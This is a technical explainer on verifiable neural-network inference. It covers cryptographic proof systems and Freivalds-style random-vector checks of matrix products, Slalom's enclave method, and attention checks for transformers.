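# Cheap probabilistic checks of neural network computation

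## What is checked, by whom, and what a full proof costs

A neural network computes an output from an input using its weights, a large set of numbers fixed during training. Most people who use a large network, such as the language model behind a chat service, don't run it themselves. A company runs it on its own machines and sends back the result. Running a trained network is called inference, and verifiable inference is the study of how someone outside the company can test whether it ran the network it says it ran. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a client who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text, and cannot tell from it which model wrote it or whether the server cut the answer short.

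A chip with a built-in signing key can attest to the code it ran, if everyone trusts the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof needs no such trust, but producing one takes many times as much work as running the computation. Probabilistic checks take far less work than a proof, but have a small chance of giving the wrong answer.

### The claim and the two parties

The provider runs the network and makes a claim about it; the verifier tests the claim. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, write the provider's obligations down as a specification, which covers the model's architecture and weights, the number format of the arithmetic, the sampling settings and the sampling seed. Sampling is the step that turns numbers into text. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The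 server then picks one. It can always take the likeliest (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random, with a temperature setting that governs how often unlikely tokens come up and a seed that fixes the draws. In Solberg's notation the claim is

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the output, W the weights, x the input and r the seed, and F stands for the whole procedure, number formats and sampling rule included.

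The verifier may be a customer of a company that hosts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a company can secretly save money in several ways. *FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists using a smaller model under heavy load, storing weights in fewer bits than advertised, skipping layers, truncating the context and reusing a cached answer to a similar earlier question. Solberg measured the effect of using fewer bits. On one GPU (the graphics processor on which most networks run), with 32 conversations of the model Qwen2.5-32B to serve, an ordinary server returned 196 tokens a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 366 in 8-bit arithmetic, partly because the smaller weights left memory free for more conversations at once. The 8-bit model's most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at 95.5% of positions in a test text, and its score on the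 multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 83.2% to 83.0%, so a customer would hardly notice the change from the replies.

Providers also make unintentional mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and prevented the most likely tokens from being picked, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. They also cite Moonshot AI's 2025 comparison of companies serving its Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of how the model called external tools. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether the differences came from cost-cutting or error.

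The verifier may instead be an inspector who wants to know whether a data centre ran what its operator says it ran, when the operator will not hand over the weights and prompts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that runs the check inside the monitored facility, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. The hardware for re-executing the work is separate from a small set of security-critical devices. The design needs no new chips, but it requires guards, access controls and an inspection of the wiring.

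In both cases the verifier has the weights or can operate equipment that has them, unlike a customer of a closed model. Song notes that such a customer lacks the weights, the full context (which may include a hidden system prompt) and the seed. The customer therefore cannot use a check that recomputes anything, and must rely on a proof or an intermediary whom both sides trust.

### What a forward pass computes

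One run of a network from input to output is a forward pass. The elementary unit is the neuron, whose value, or activation, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write as

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i).

A neuron multiplies each incoming activation a_i by a weight w_ij, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to the sum. The sums for a whole layer of neurons and many tokens form a matrix product, and φ acts on each entry separately.

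Nearly all current language models are transformers, which repeat this pattern in layers. The network represents each token by a vector of d numbers (d is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model), so a text of n tokens becomes a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Each layer starts with a step called attention, which lets tokens draw on earlier tokens. It computes three products with weight matrices, Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, and then a table of scores, QKᵀ, for how strongly each token should draw on each other one. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and a further product with V mixes the tokens in those proportions. A feed-forward block then multiplies by one weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by another weight matrix. The layer adds these results to X, with some rescaling, and passes the sum on. The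 result after the last layer is the final hidden state. One more matrix product turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the server picks the next token from these scores, which are called logits. The intermediate numbers in the whole computation are called activations.

Matrix products take far more computation than non-linear steps. If X has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, multiplying it by a square weight matrix of the same size takes 4,096³ multiply-and-add steps, about 69 billion. Applying a non-linear function to the result takes only one evaluation for each of its 17 million entries. A verifier can therefore recompute the non-linear steps and needs a shortcut only for the products.

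A provider can cut the cost of running a model by quantising it, which means storing its weights or activations in fewer bits. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion weights, which take 65 GB at 16 bits each and about 16 GB at 4 bits. Rounding each weight to a coarser grid slightly changes every product, and a verifier hopes to detect these changes.

A server runs the network in two modes. In prefill it has the whole text and computes all n rows of X in parallel, which works because attention never makes a row depend on a row below it. In decode it generates new text one token at a time, because it cannot compute a token's row before it has picked that token. It keeps K and V for the earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The arithmetic per token is the same in both modes, but each decode step has to move all the weights from the GPU's main memory to its arithmetic units to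 compute one new row per conversation, whereas prefill spreads the same traffic over thousands of rows. In Solberg's test, an 8-bit server read a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds and then needed about 0.6 seconds to generate 15 more tokens. Serving many conversations together narrows the gap, and Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput in practice at three to five times that of decode. The verifier receives the finished text, so it can run the prompt and answer through the network as one prefill, even though the provider had to generate the answer token by token.

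### Why two honest runs differ

The simplest check, repeating the run and comparing the results, fails because GPUs round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the sum. A floating-point number stores its leading digits in its mantissa. The mantissa has only 7 bits in bf16, a format common in serving language models, against 23 in the 32-bit format fp32 (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *TOPLOC*). Between 256 and 512, bf16 can therefore represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPU programs usually add in 32 bits and round to 16 at the end, which makes such differences smaller but does not remove them.

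A matrix product contains thousands of long sums, and the order in which a GPU adds them up, which affects rounding, can vary even when the server is honest. The order depends on the kernel (the GPU routine that carries out the operation), and the server's software may choose a different kernel when the batch size (the number of requests processed together) changes with traffic. The order also varies with the GPU model, the software version, and how a matrix is split across several GPUs. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the network's sub-blocks, called experts, other customers' requests in the same batch can even affect which experts a token uses. Ong and colleagues add that rounding affects small activations most, because many of them are the difference between two nearly equal numbers and so have few accurate digits. Large activations tend to come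 out the same on every machine.

These differences are slight in the activations but can change the generated text completely. When the two likeliest tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny shift can change which one ranks first, and the two runs then continue from different texts. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab ran the same input through one inference engine 1,000 times, using Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding, which adds no deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues report that the runs gave 80 different outputs.

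Thinking Machines Lab also showed that this can be fixed with kernels whose results do not depend on the batch. If the provider and the verifier both use such kernels, with the same model, software and GPU type, their results are identical and the verifier can test for exact equality. But a customer comparing several hosting companies does not own the same hardware, and the companies have not adopted the kernels. Without exact equality, the verifier must set a tolerance, the largest mismatch it accepts as ordinary noise, and it will not catch a provider whose cheating changes the results by less than that.

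### What a cryptographic proof costs

Cryptographic proofs avoid the tolerance because the provider replaces the network with a version that works in whole numbers, where sums do not depend on order. The provider also publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them in advance. For each reply, it records the intermediate values and constructs a proof that they satisfy the equations linking each step to the next. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU. For a text of 16,384 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion table look-ups.

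Anchuri and colleagues, citing a 2022 source, put the usual overhead of such proofs at a thousand times the computation or more. The best-known figures for language models come from zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds and 803 seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). Later papers disagree on what these two numbers mean. Solberg reads the 986 seconds as the time to commit to the model, which the provider does once, and the 803 seconds as the time to prove a text of 2,048 tokens. On that reading, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 13 minutes to prove. This is the more plausible reading, since one forward pass over a finished text covers all its positions and the provider does not have to prove each token separately. Ong and colleagues instead read the numbers as the times to generate and validate a proof for a single forward pass, and multiplied them by 2,000 passes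 to get 23 and 18 days for the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues repeat this extrapolation.

Proofs have become much faster since. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove every token of a generated answer, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a Gemma 3 model. Two systems from November 2026 hold the best published times for large models. Anthropic's FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with about 400 billion parameters, and Solberg's system on Qwen models. Solberg sets them beside zkLLM:

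| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13.0 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2 billion parameters in use per token | 24 texts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
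| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |

The newer systems ran on faster GPUs than zkLLM did, which accounts for part of the gain. The figures for FlashProve and Sable come from their developers. At public GPU prices, the proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

Proving is still far slower than ordinary serving. Solberg's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as the same work in his own whole-number engine, and about 90 times as long as in a standard 8-bit server. FlashProve's overhead per GPU was about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking is easy by comparison, taking 17 seconds on 24 processor threads for FlashProve and 19 seconds on a single core for Solberg's shorter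 proof.

Despite the overhead, these proofs cover less than an ordinary service would need. FlashProve handles only deterministic decoding and texts of at most 1,024 tokens, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, and by default each proof covers one generated token. Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including random sampling, but its proofs are 106 to 477 MiB and leak information about the weights, so they suit only open models. Neither system proves anything about the floating-point model that most servers run. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the bf16 original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference against their whole-number model, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually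 Answering You*, reports that none matched its top choice at every token. An honest provider who serves in floating point may therefore be unable to produce a proof at all, which is Song's main objection to the approach.

### The errors a check can make

A false alarm is an honest computation that the check rejects, and a missed cheat is a dishonest computation that it accepts. If a check has a tolerance, loosening it reduces false alarms but increases missed cheats. Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by collecting scores from runs on trusted hardware, pooling the scores from every configuration they regard as acceptable, and rejecting scores outside that range. A common summary of how well a score separates honest from dishonest runs across all possible tolerances is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest run scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of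 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Even a check with a high AUC can raise many false alarms at scale. For example, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about a thousand false alarms in a million honest replies.

Soundness error is a stricter measure than the rate of missed cheats. It is the largest probability, over the verifier's random choices, that any false claim passes, even one designed by someone who knows exactly how the check works. It is established by a theorem, whereas a rate of missed cheats is measured on cheats somebody tried and can be zero for those but high for one nobody thought of. Solberg states a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive form of his proof, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A check that takes little compute can tolerate a far larger soundness error if the verifier can repeat it. For example, a false claim that passes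 one test with probability 1/2 passes all 20 independent tests about once in a million.

### Two families of cheap check

Algebraic tests work because checking a matrix product takes far less computation than producing it. The provider sends the input and output matrices of a product, and the verifier, who knows the weights, runs a Freivalds check, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. The soundness error has a proven bound in whole-number arithmetic, but rounding complicates the check. The main burden is the amount of data the provider must send. Ong and colleagues calculate that for Llama 3.1 8B the final hidden state alone takes 262 KB for every 32 tokens. An algebraic test of the whole network needs activations from every layer.

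Comparison with a trusted rerun requires less work from the provider and more from the verifier, who runs the claimed model over the finished text in one prefill. The verifier then compares its activations with an activation fingerprint, a short summary that the provider computed while serving, or compares the provider's tokens with those the rerun would have picked. The verifier needs the weights and enough GPU memory to hold them. But the rerun takes a single prefill on the verifier's hardware, while a FlashProve proof takes the provider 70 to 95 times the GPU time of a prefill. These comparisons give statistical evidence, with error rates measured in experiments on particular models, machines and cheats.

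## Checking one matrix product with a random vector

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a matrix product without recomputing it.

Suppose a provider claims that C = AB, where A, B and C are matrices of whole numbers with n rows and n columns. The verifier has all three and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a finite set S of numbers, and draw a vector s of n entries, each one independently and uniformly at random from S.
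2. Multiply B by s, which gives a vector, and multiply A by that vector. The result is A(Bs).
3. Multiply C by s.
4. Accept if Cs and A(Bs) agree in every entry, and reject otherwise.

Since A(Bs) equals (AB)s, a correct C always passes. Because Bs is a vector, the verifier never multiplies two matrices together. It computes three matrix–vector products of n² multiplications each, whereas computing AB takes n³ multiplications.

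Freivalds drew the entries of s from {0, 1}, so Cs is the sum of a random subset of C's columns. A wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/2.

The vector has to be random because any fixed vector misses some errors. The Huang–Abraham scheme, an error-detection method published in 1984, compares the row and column totals of a product with totals computed from A and B. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) shows how it fails. Let A have rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). If a memory fault swaps its two columns, the rows become (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row totals are still 11 and 13 and both column totals are still 12, so the scheme accepts the wrong matrix. Comparing row totals is the same as running a Freivalds check with s = (1, 1) every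 time. With a random s, the swapped matrix gives a result that is off by s₁ − s₂ in the first row and s₂ − s₁ in the second, so the check misses the swap only when s₁ = s₂. If the entries are drawn from {0, 1}, this happens with probability 1/2.

### Why a wrong product rarely passes

Suppose C is wrong, and let D = C − AB be the matrix of its errors. The verifier accepts exactly when Ds = 0. Since C is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of Ds is the sum

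D_i1 s_1 + D_i2 s_2 + … + D_in s_n,

and the verifier can accept only if this sum is 0.

Once every entry of s except s_j is fixed, the terms of the sum other than D_ij s_j add up to some number T. The sum is then 0 only if s_j = −T/D_ij. The verifier draws s_j from |S| equally likely values, where |S| is the number of elements in S, and at most one of them equals −T/D_ij. The chance of acceptance is therefore at most 1/|S|. This bound holds for any values of the other entries of s, so it also holds when they are random.

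The bound does not depend on the size of the matrices or the number of errors, so it is the same whether one entry out of 16.8 million is wrong or all of them are. It also holds for errors designed by someone who knew everything about the method except s.

To reduce the soundness error, a verifier draws k independent vectors and accepts C only if it passes with all of them. A wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/|S|^k. Repetition adds no false alarms in exact arithmetic, because a correct product passes with every vector. A larger S also reduces the error, and a single vector with entries from a set of a million numbers does about as well as twenty vectors of zeros and ones.

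### Why the arithmetic is modulo a prime

The proof assumes that the verifier can test two results for exact equality. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can make the two sides of a true equation differ slightly. Whole numbers avoid this problem, but they grow with every multiplication until they no longer fit the formats that processors handle quickly. The verifier therefore works modulo a number p, keeping only the remainder of each result after division by p.

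The modulus has to be prime because the proof divides by D_ij. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number has exactly one inverse, so the check misses a given error for exactly one value of s_j. With other moduli, it can miss the error for many values. For example, if one entry of C is off by 50 and the verifier works modulo 100, the check misses the error whenever the matching entry of s is even. This happens half the time, even if S contains 100 numbers.

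Because the test works modulo p, a provider could add p to any entry of C without changing the result. The prime must therefore be larger than the range of values an honest computation can produce, and the verifier must reject any entry outside that range.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), a system for checking image-recognition networks, uses the prime p = 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million. It multiplies weights and inputs by 256 and rounds them to whole numbers, which lowered the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The prime is just below 2²⁴ because 32-bit floating-point numbers, which processors handle very quickly, can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly.

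The choice of S involves a similar trade-off. A single check modulo p cannot have a soundness error below 1/p, or about 1 in 17 million here, because S cannot contain more than p different numbers. Tramèr and Boneh wanted an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion, so they used two vectors with entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. Each product of an entry of s and a 24-bit value then stays below 2⁴³. The 64-bit format they used for the check holds whole numbers exactly up to 2⁵³, so the verifier can add up 1,024 products before it has to take a remainder, a slow operation. Using more vectors with smaller entries would have required fewer remainders, but the extra multiplications would have taken more time than this saved.

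Ji and colleagues also describe a version that builds the vector (1, r, r², …) from a single random number r. In floating point, the high powers of r quickly become too large or too small to store, but modulo a prime they stay in range. An error passes only if r is a root of a certain polynomial, which has at most n − 1 roots. For n = 4,096 and the prime above, the soundness error is about 1 in 4,100 per check, much weaker than the 1 in 17 million possible with n independent random entries.

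### Counting multiplications

For n = 4,096, a Freivalds check with one vector takes 3 × 4,096² multiplications, about 50 million. Computing the product takes 4,096³, about 69 billion, which is about 1,365 times as many.

In a neural network the claim usually has the form Y = XW, where W is a weight matrix and X holds one row of activations per token. If X has 4,096 rows, the figures above apply. But during decoding a server produces one row at a time, so a verifier that wants to check each token as it arrives has only a vector x and a claimed result y = xW. Computing xW directly takes 4,096², or 16.8 million, multiplications. The check compares ys with x(Ws), and computing Ws alone takes as many, so the verifier would do slightly more work than if it computed xW itself.

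One remedy is to wait until the answer is complete and check all the rows together. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets a laptop check a remote server's work, does this without storing the rows. For each token, the verifier draws a secret random coefficient, multiplies that token's x and y by it, and adds the results to running totals of the inputs and outputs. At the end, it checks whether the input total times W equals the output total. If any token's claim was false, the totals will not match, except with probability 1/p. This is a Freivalds check with the random vector on the other side of the matrices.

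The other remedy is to draw s and compute Ws once, before any request arrives, which works because W does not change between requests. Checking y = xW then takes two inner products, x with Ws and y with s, for a total of 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million, or 2,048 times fewer. The verifier can also store Ws, which has only 4,096 numbers, instead of W. For Qwen3-32B, an open model whose weights take 32 GB in 8-bit form, Merbaum and colleagues stored 84 MB of these precomputed products and scaling factors on a laptop. The laptop then checked the 257 matrix products behind one token in 8.5 milliseconds.

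### An example modulo 101

Take p = 101, and let W have rows (2, 1) and (3, 4). For the input x = (5, 7), the correct output is

y = (5×2 + 7×3, 5×1 + 7×4) = (31, 33).

The verifier has drawn s = (10, 3) and computed Ws = (2×10 + 1×3, 3×10 + 4×3) = (23, 42) in advance. It now works out both sides:

- x · Ws = 5×23 + 7×42 = 409, which leaves the remainder 5 after division by 101.
- y · s = 31×10 + 33×3 = 409, which also leaves 5.

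The two sides agree, so the verifier accepts. If the provider sends (31, 34) instead, the second calculation gives 412, which leaves 8, so the verifier rejects.

The false answer (34, 23) passes because 34×10 + 23×3 is again 409. It differs from the true answer by (3, −10), and the product of this difference with s is 3×10 − 10×3 = 0. If the provider chose the answer without knowing s, the verifier was unlucky. Of the 10,201 vectors s that the verifier could have drawn, 101 let this error through, or 1 in 101, the maximum the bound allows.

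A provider who knew s could pass the check with a wrong answer every time. For example, it could change the first entry from 31 to 34, which adds 30 to the sum, and lower the second entry by 10 to subtract the 30 again. With a vector of 4,096 entries, the provider could take the output of a cheaper model and change a single entry to make the sum come out right.

### Keeping the vector secret, or drawing it late

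The bound of 1/|S| therefore applies only if the provider chooses its answer without knowing s. A verifier can ensure this by keeping s secret, or by drawing s after the provider has sent its answer or a commitment to it.

The verifier can compute Ws once and reuse it for many requests, as long as it keeps both s and Ws secret. Ws has to stay secret because W is often public, and anyone who has both W and Ws can usually solve for s.

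Reusing a secret s weakens the guarantee slowly. Each false answer passes with probability at most 1/|S|^k, so the probability that at least one of m false answers passes is at most m/|S|^k. Tramèr and Boneh use the same secret vectors for every layer of a network. Their error is 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer, so a provider's chance of getting a wrong result accepted in a 50-layer network is at most about one in 22 billion. If the verifier kept the same vectors for a million runs, the bound would rise to about one in 22,000.

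This calculation does not cover what happens after a false answer has passed, if the provider learns that it did. In the example, the provider could try adding (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on to correct answers until the verifier accepts one. The error (1, 64) passes, because 10 + 3×64 = 202 is a multiple of 101. The provider can then add (1, 64), or any multiple of it, to every answer, because whether an error passes depends only on s and not on x. Modulo a large prime, this search would take millions of attempts on average, and a verifier who stops using the provider after one rejection ends it at once. A verifier who keeps using the provider after a rejection should at least replace s. Merbaum and colleagues criticise Slalom's reusable secret for leaking over repeated queries, and recommend new vectors once the verifier has detected cheating.

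If the verifier draws s after the provider has committed to its results, s need not be secret, because the provider can no longer use it. This adds little work when the verifier checks a whole text at once, since computing Ws is then only a third of an already small computation. For a single vector, it removes the entire saving. Preparing a new s also takes longer in practice than the operation count suggests, because the verifier has to read all the weights each time. On a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card, Merbaum and colleagues needed more than 7 seconds to prepare a new s for every matrix of Qwen3-32B, and most of that time went to reading the 32 GB of weights from disk.

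Merbaum and colleagues' own method avoids most of this reading. It starts from a vector s with only a few non-zero entries, so computing Ws involves only a few columns of W. Used alone, a vector with 31 non-zero entries out of 4,096 would miss an error in a single entry of y more than 99% of the time. The method therefore first applies an error-correcting code, a fixed, public transformation that turns y into a longer vector in which any error, however small, affects a large share of the entries. In their tests on single matrices, the share was at least half, so 31 randomly chosen entries all miss the error with probability at most 2⁻³¹. Two rounds bring the soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰.

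The code also has to be applied to W, which is slow but involves no secret, so anyone can do it once and publish the result for others to recompute. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, this took over two minutes on one processor thread. Checking a product of that matrix with a vector then took 4 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds to compute it. With 1,024 rows and columns, checking and computing both took a quarter of a millisecond, so checking saved no time. To prepare new vectors quickly, the verifier has to store the transformed weights, which for Qwen3-32B fill 256 GB of disk, eight times as much as the weights themselves. Preparing a new vector reads only 747 MB of this and takes about 1.5 seconds.

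### Measured speed

Tramèr and Boneh timed the check inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. For square matrices with up to 2,048 rows, verifying a product was 4 to 8 times as fast as computing it. Based on the number of multiplications, a check with two vectors should be about 340 times as fast for the largest matrices. The measured speedup was smaller partly because the check used 64-bit numbers and remainders while the ordinary product used 32-bit numbers, and partly because the enclave had only 128 MB of protected memory. On the same processor outside the enclave, verifying was 10 to 100 times as fast as computing, and the speedup increased with matrix size.

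GPUs show a similar gap. In *Kernel Contracts*, a proposal for specifying what GPU routines must compute, Veit (2026) timed a Freivalds check with ten vectors on three chips. The table gives the check's time as a percentage of the product's time, in 32-bit floating point. The second column gives the percentage expected from the number of multiplications alone, 30/n.

| Rows and columns (n) | By counting multiplications | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | Nvidia H100 |
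|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
| 2,048 | 1.5% | 16.6% | 87.1% | 42.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.73% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 8,192 | 0.37% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 16,384 | 0.18% | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.09% | out of memory | 0.59% | 0.48% |

For small matrices on the two data-centre chips, the check takes longer than the product. At n = 4,096, the check is 7 to 19 times as fast as computing the product, depending on the chip, but based on the operation count it would be 137 times as fast. Veit both wrote the program and took these measurements, though the program and its logs are public.

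The main reason for the gap is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move numbers from its main memory to its arithmetic units. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a GPU reads 34 million numbers and uses each of them in 4,096 multiplications. It can keep blocks of numbers close to the arithmetic units and reuse them, so the units stay busy. A check with a single vector reads all three matrices, 50 million numbers, and uses each number once. The arithmetic takes almost no time, so the units spend most of the check waiting for data.

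Checking with several vectors at once reduces the waste, because the GPU can read each number once and use it for every vector. Veit puts the ten vectors side by side into a thin matrix with ten columns and does three matrix products instead of thirty matrix–vector products. The number of multiplications is the same, but on the H100 the check at n = 4,096 falls from 55% of the product's time to 8%. Each additional vector therefore adds little time on a GPU, at least up to about eight vectors, where Veit finds that the thin products start to run at near full speed.

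The gain is smaller in bf16 because GPUs have special circuits that speed up large bf16 products, and the thin products in the check make poor use of them. At n = 32,768, the check takes 2.69% of the product's time on the H100 and 1.55% on the MI300X, compared with about half a percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Veit estimates that it would drop below 1% only at about 131,000 rows and columns on the H100 and 65,000 on the MI300X. The layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B are only 4,096 numbers wide. Checking more tokens at once helps only a little, since Ws is computed just once for all the rows, but every additional row of X and Y still has to be read.

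A precomputed check of a single token should come closer to its theoretical gain, because memory bandwidth limits the computation it replaces as well. To compute xW directly, a chip reads all 16.8 million weights and uses each once. The check reads only x, y, s and Ws, a total of 16,384 numbers.

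## Checking every layer of a network

A Freivalds check tests whether y = xW for a particular x. To test a whole network, the verifier must also know that each layer received the right x. The first x is the network's input, which the verifier already knows. After checking the first product, the verifier can apply the non-linear function itself to get the correct input to the second product, and continue in this way up to the output. Tramèr and Boneh used this method in Slalom in 2018.

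### Slalom's procedure

In Slalom the verifier is an enclave inside the provider's own machine. The customer trusts the enclave but not the rest of the machine, and sends it an image over an encrypted connection. The enclave has the weights and could run the network alone, but slowly. With MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, it classified 16 images a second, while a GPU managed 900. The enclave therefore hands the matrix products to a GPU in the same machine, which the provider may have tampered with, and checks what comes back:

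1. Before any image arrives, the enclave draws two secret random vectors, multiplies every weight matrix by them and stores the results.
2. It sends the first layer's input x₁ to the GPU, which returns y₁. An honest GPU returns x₁W₁.
3. The enclave runs the precomputed check on y₁ with both vectors. If either check fails, it stops and gives the customer no answer.
4. It applies the non-linear function to y₁, which gives x₂, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next layer.
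5. After the last layer, it sends the result to the customer.

Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256 before rounding them, so the scale grows with every product. For example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 128 and an activation of 1.25 becomes 320. Their product is 40,960, or 0.625 × 256². The enclave divides each checked result by 256 and rounds again, which here gives 160, or 0.625 × 256. Without this step, the scale would reach 2²⁴ after the second layer, which is more than the modulus, 2²⁴ − 3. Rounding is not linear, so a Freivalds check cannot cover it and the enclave has to do it along with the non-linear function.

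Before the division, the modulus limits real values to a range of about 256. Tramèr and Boneh found that their networks stayed within this range, but the encoding doesn't guarantee that other networks will.

The error bound of about 1 in 22 billion for a 50-layer network is the sum of the bounds for the individual layers. If a wrong final output is accepted, some layer must have been the first to return a wrong product, and that product must have passed both of its checks.

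The bound assumes that the two vectors stay secret, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to read enclave memory through side channels such as timing. Tramèr and Boneh consider such leaks a minor concern, because a network performs the same operations whatever its input. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, point out that a leak can also weaken the correctness guarantee if it exposes secrets used for verification.

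### What Slalom gained on image networks

The tests ran the enclave on a single thread of a desktop Intel processor from 2015 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. The table gives throughput relative to running the whole network in the enclave, and the share of test images each network classified correctly before and after conversion to whole numbers.

| Network | Linear layers | Weights | Numbers passing in and out of linear layers, per image | Speed-up | Accuracy before and after |
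|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16 | 138.4 million | 22.7 million | up to 20.3 | 71.0%, 70.6% |
| MobileNet | 28 | 4.2 million | 10.5 million | 3.6 | 70.7%, 70.5% |
| MobileNet, fused | 15 | 4.2 million | 6.7 million | 6.4 | not given |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 50 in ResNet-50 | 25.5 million in ResNet-50 | 20.4 million in ResNet-50 | 6.6 to 14.4 | 76.9%, 76.4% for ResNet-50 |

The gain from checking a layer depends on how many multiplications the layer does per input number. Most layers of these networks are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image. Convolutions are linear, so the same check works. With a 3 × 3 grid and 512 output channels, a convolution uses every input number in 4,608 multiplications, while the check uses it once per random vector. MobileNet splits its convolutions into two steps that together need less computation, so a check saves less.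 In the fused version, Tramèr and Boneh removed the non-linear function between the two steps, so the enclave could check both as a single product. This nearly doubled the speed-up.

VGG16 gains most. The arithmetic saving explains most of the gain, since on the same processor outside the enclave, where memory was no obstacle, Slalom was still 19.5 times as fast as direct computation for VGG16 and 8.9 times as fast for MobileNet. Memory may also contribute inside the enclave, because VGG16's 550 MB of weights do not fit in the 128 MB of protected memory, which slows direct computation, while the precomputed vectors take only 36 MB.

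The enclave remained the bottleneck, and the GPU took at most 10% of the running time. MobileNet ran at about 58 images a second, which is 3.6 times the enclave's speed but far below the GPU's 900. The non-linear steps also take about 1.5% of VGG16's computation on one processor thread, so the network could run at most about 67 times as fast even if the products took no time.

Classifying one image with VGG16 transfers more than 50 MB between the enclave and the GPU. This is tolerable within one machine, but Tramèr and Boneh call it prohibitive when the two are on separate machines. They say that protocols with less traffic exist but put too much extra work on the party doing the computation.

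### Which products of a transformer are fixed

A transformer has two kinds of matrix product. The first multiplies activations by weights. It is used to compute Q, K and V, to combine the outputs of the attention heads, in the feed-forward block, and to compute the final scores over the vocabulary. Because the weights do not change between requests, a verifier can check all of these products with precomputed vectors, as Slalom does.

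Attention computes the products QKᵀ and AV, where A is the matrix of fractions that softmax produces from the scores. Both factors in each product depend on the text, so the verifier cannot compute anything before the request arrives.

For short texts, the verifier could compute attention itself. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 7.5 billion multiplications per token for the products with weights. In a text of n tokens, attention takes an average of n × 4,096 multiplications per token and layer, since each token draws on about n/2 others in two products. Over 32 layers and 4,096 tokens, this is 0.54 billion per token. Ignoring the work of checking the products with weights, the verifier would do about one fifteenth of the total work. With 32,768 tokens, attention takes 4.3 billion multiplications per token, and the verifier would do more than a third.

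### Checking attention in a prefill

Transformers divide attention into heads, which run in parallel on shorter vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers has 32 heads, and each head's vectors have h = 128 entries. For one head and a text of n tokens, Q and K are n × h matrices, and the score matrix S = QKᵀ is n × n. Computing S takes n²h multiplications.

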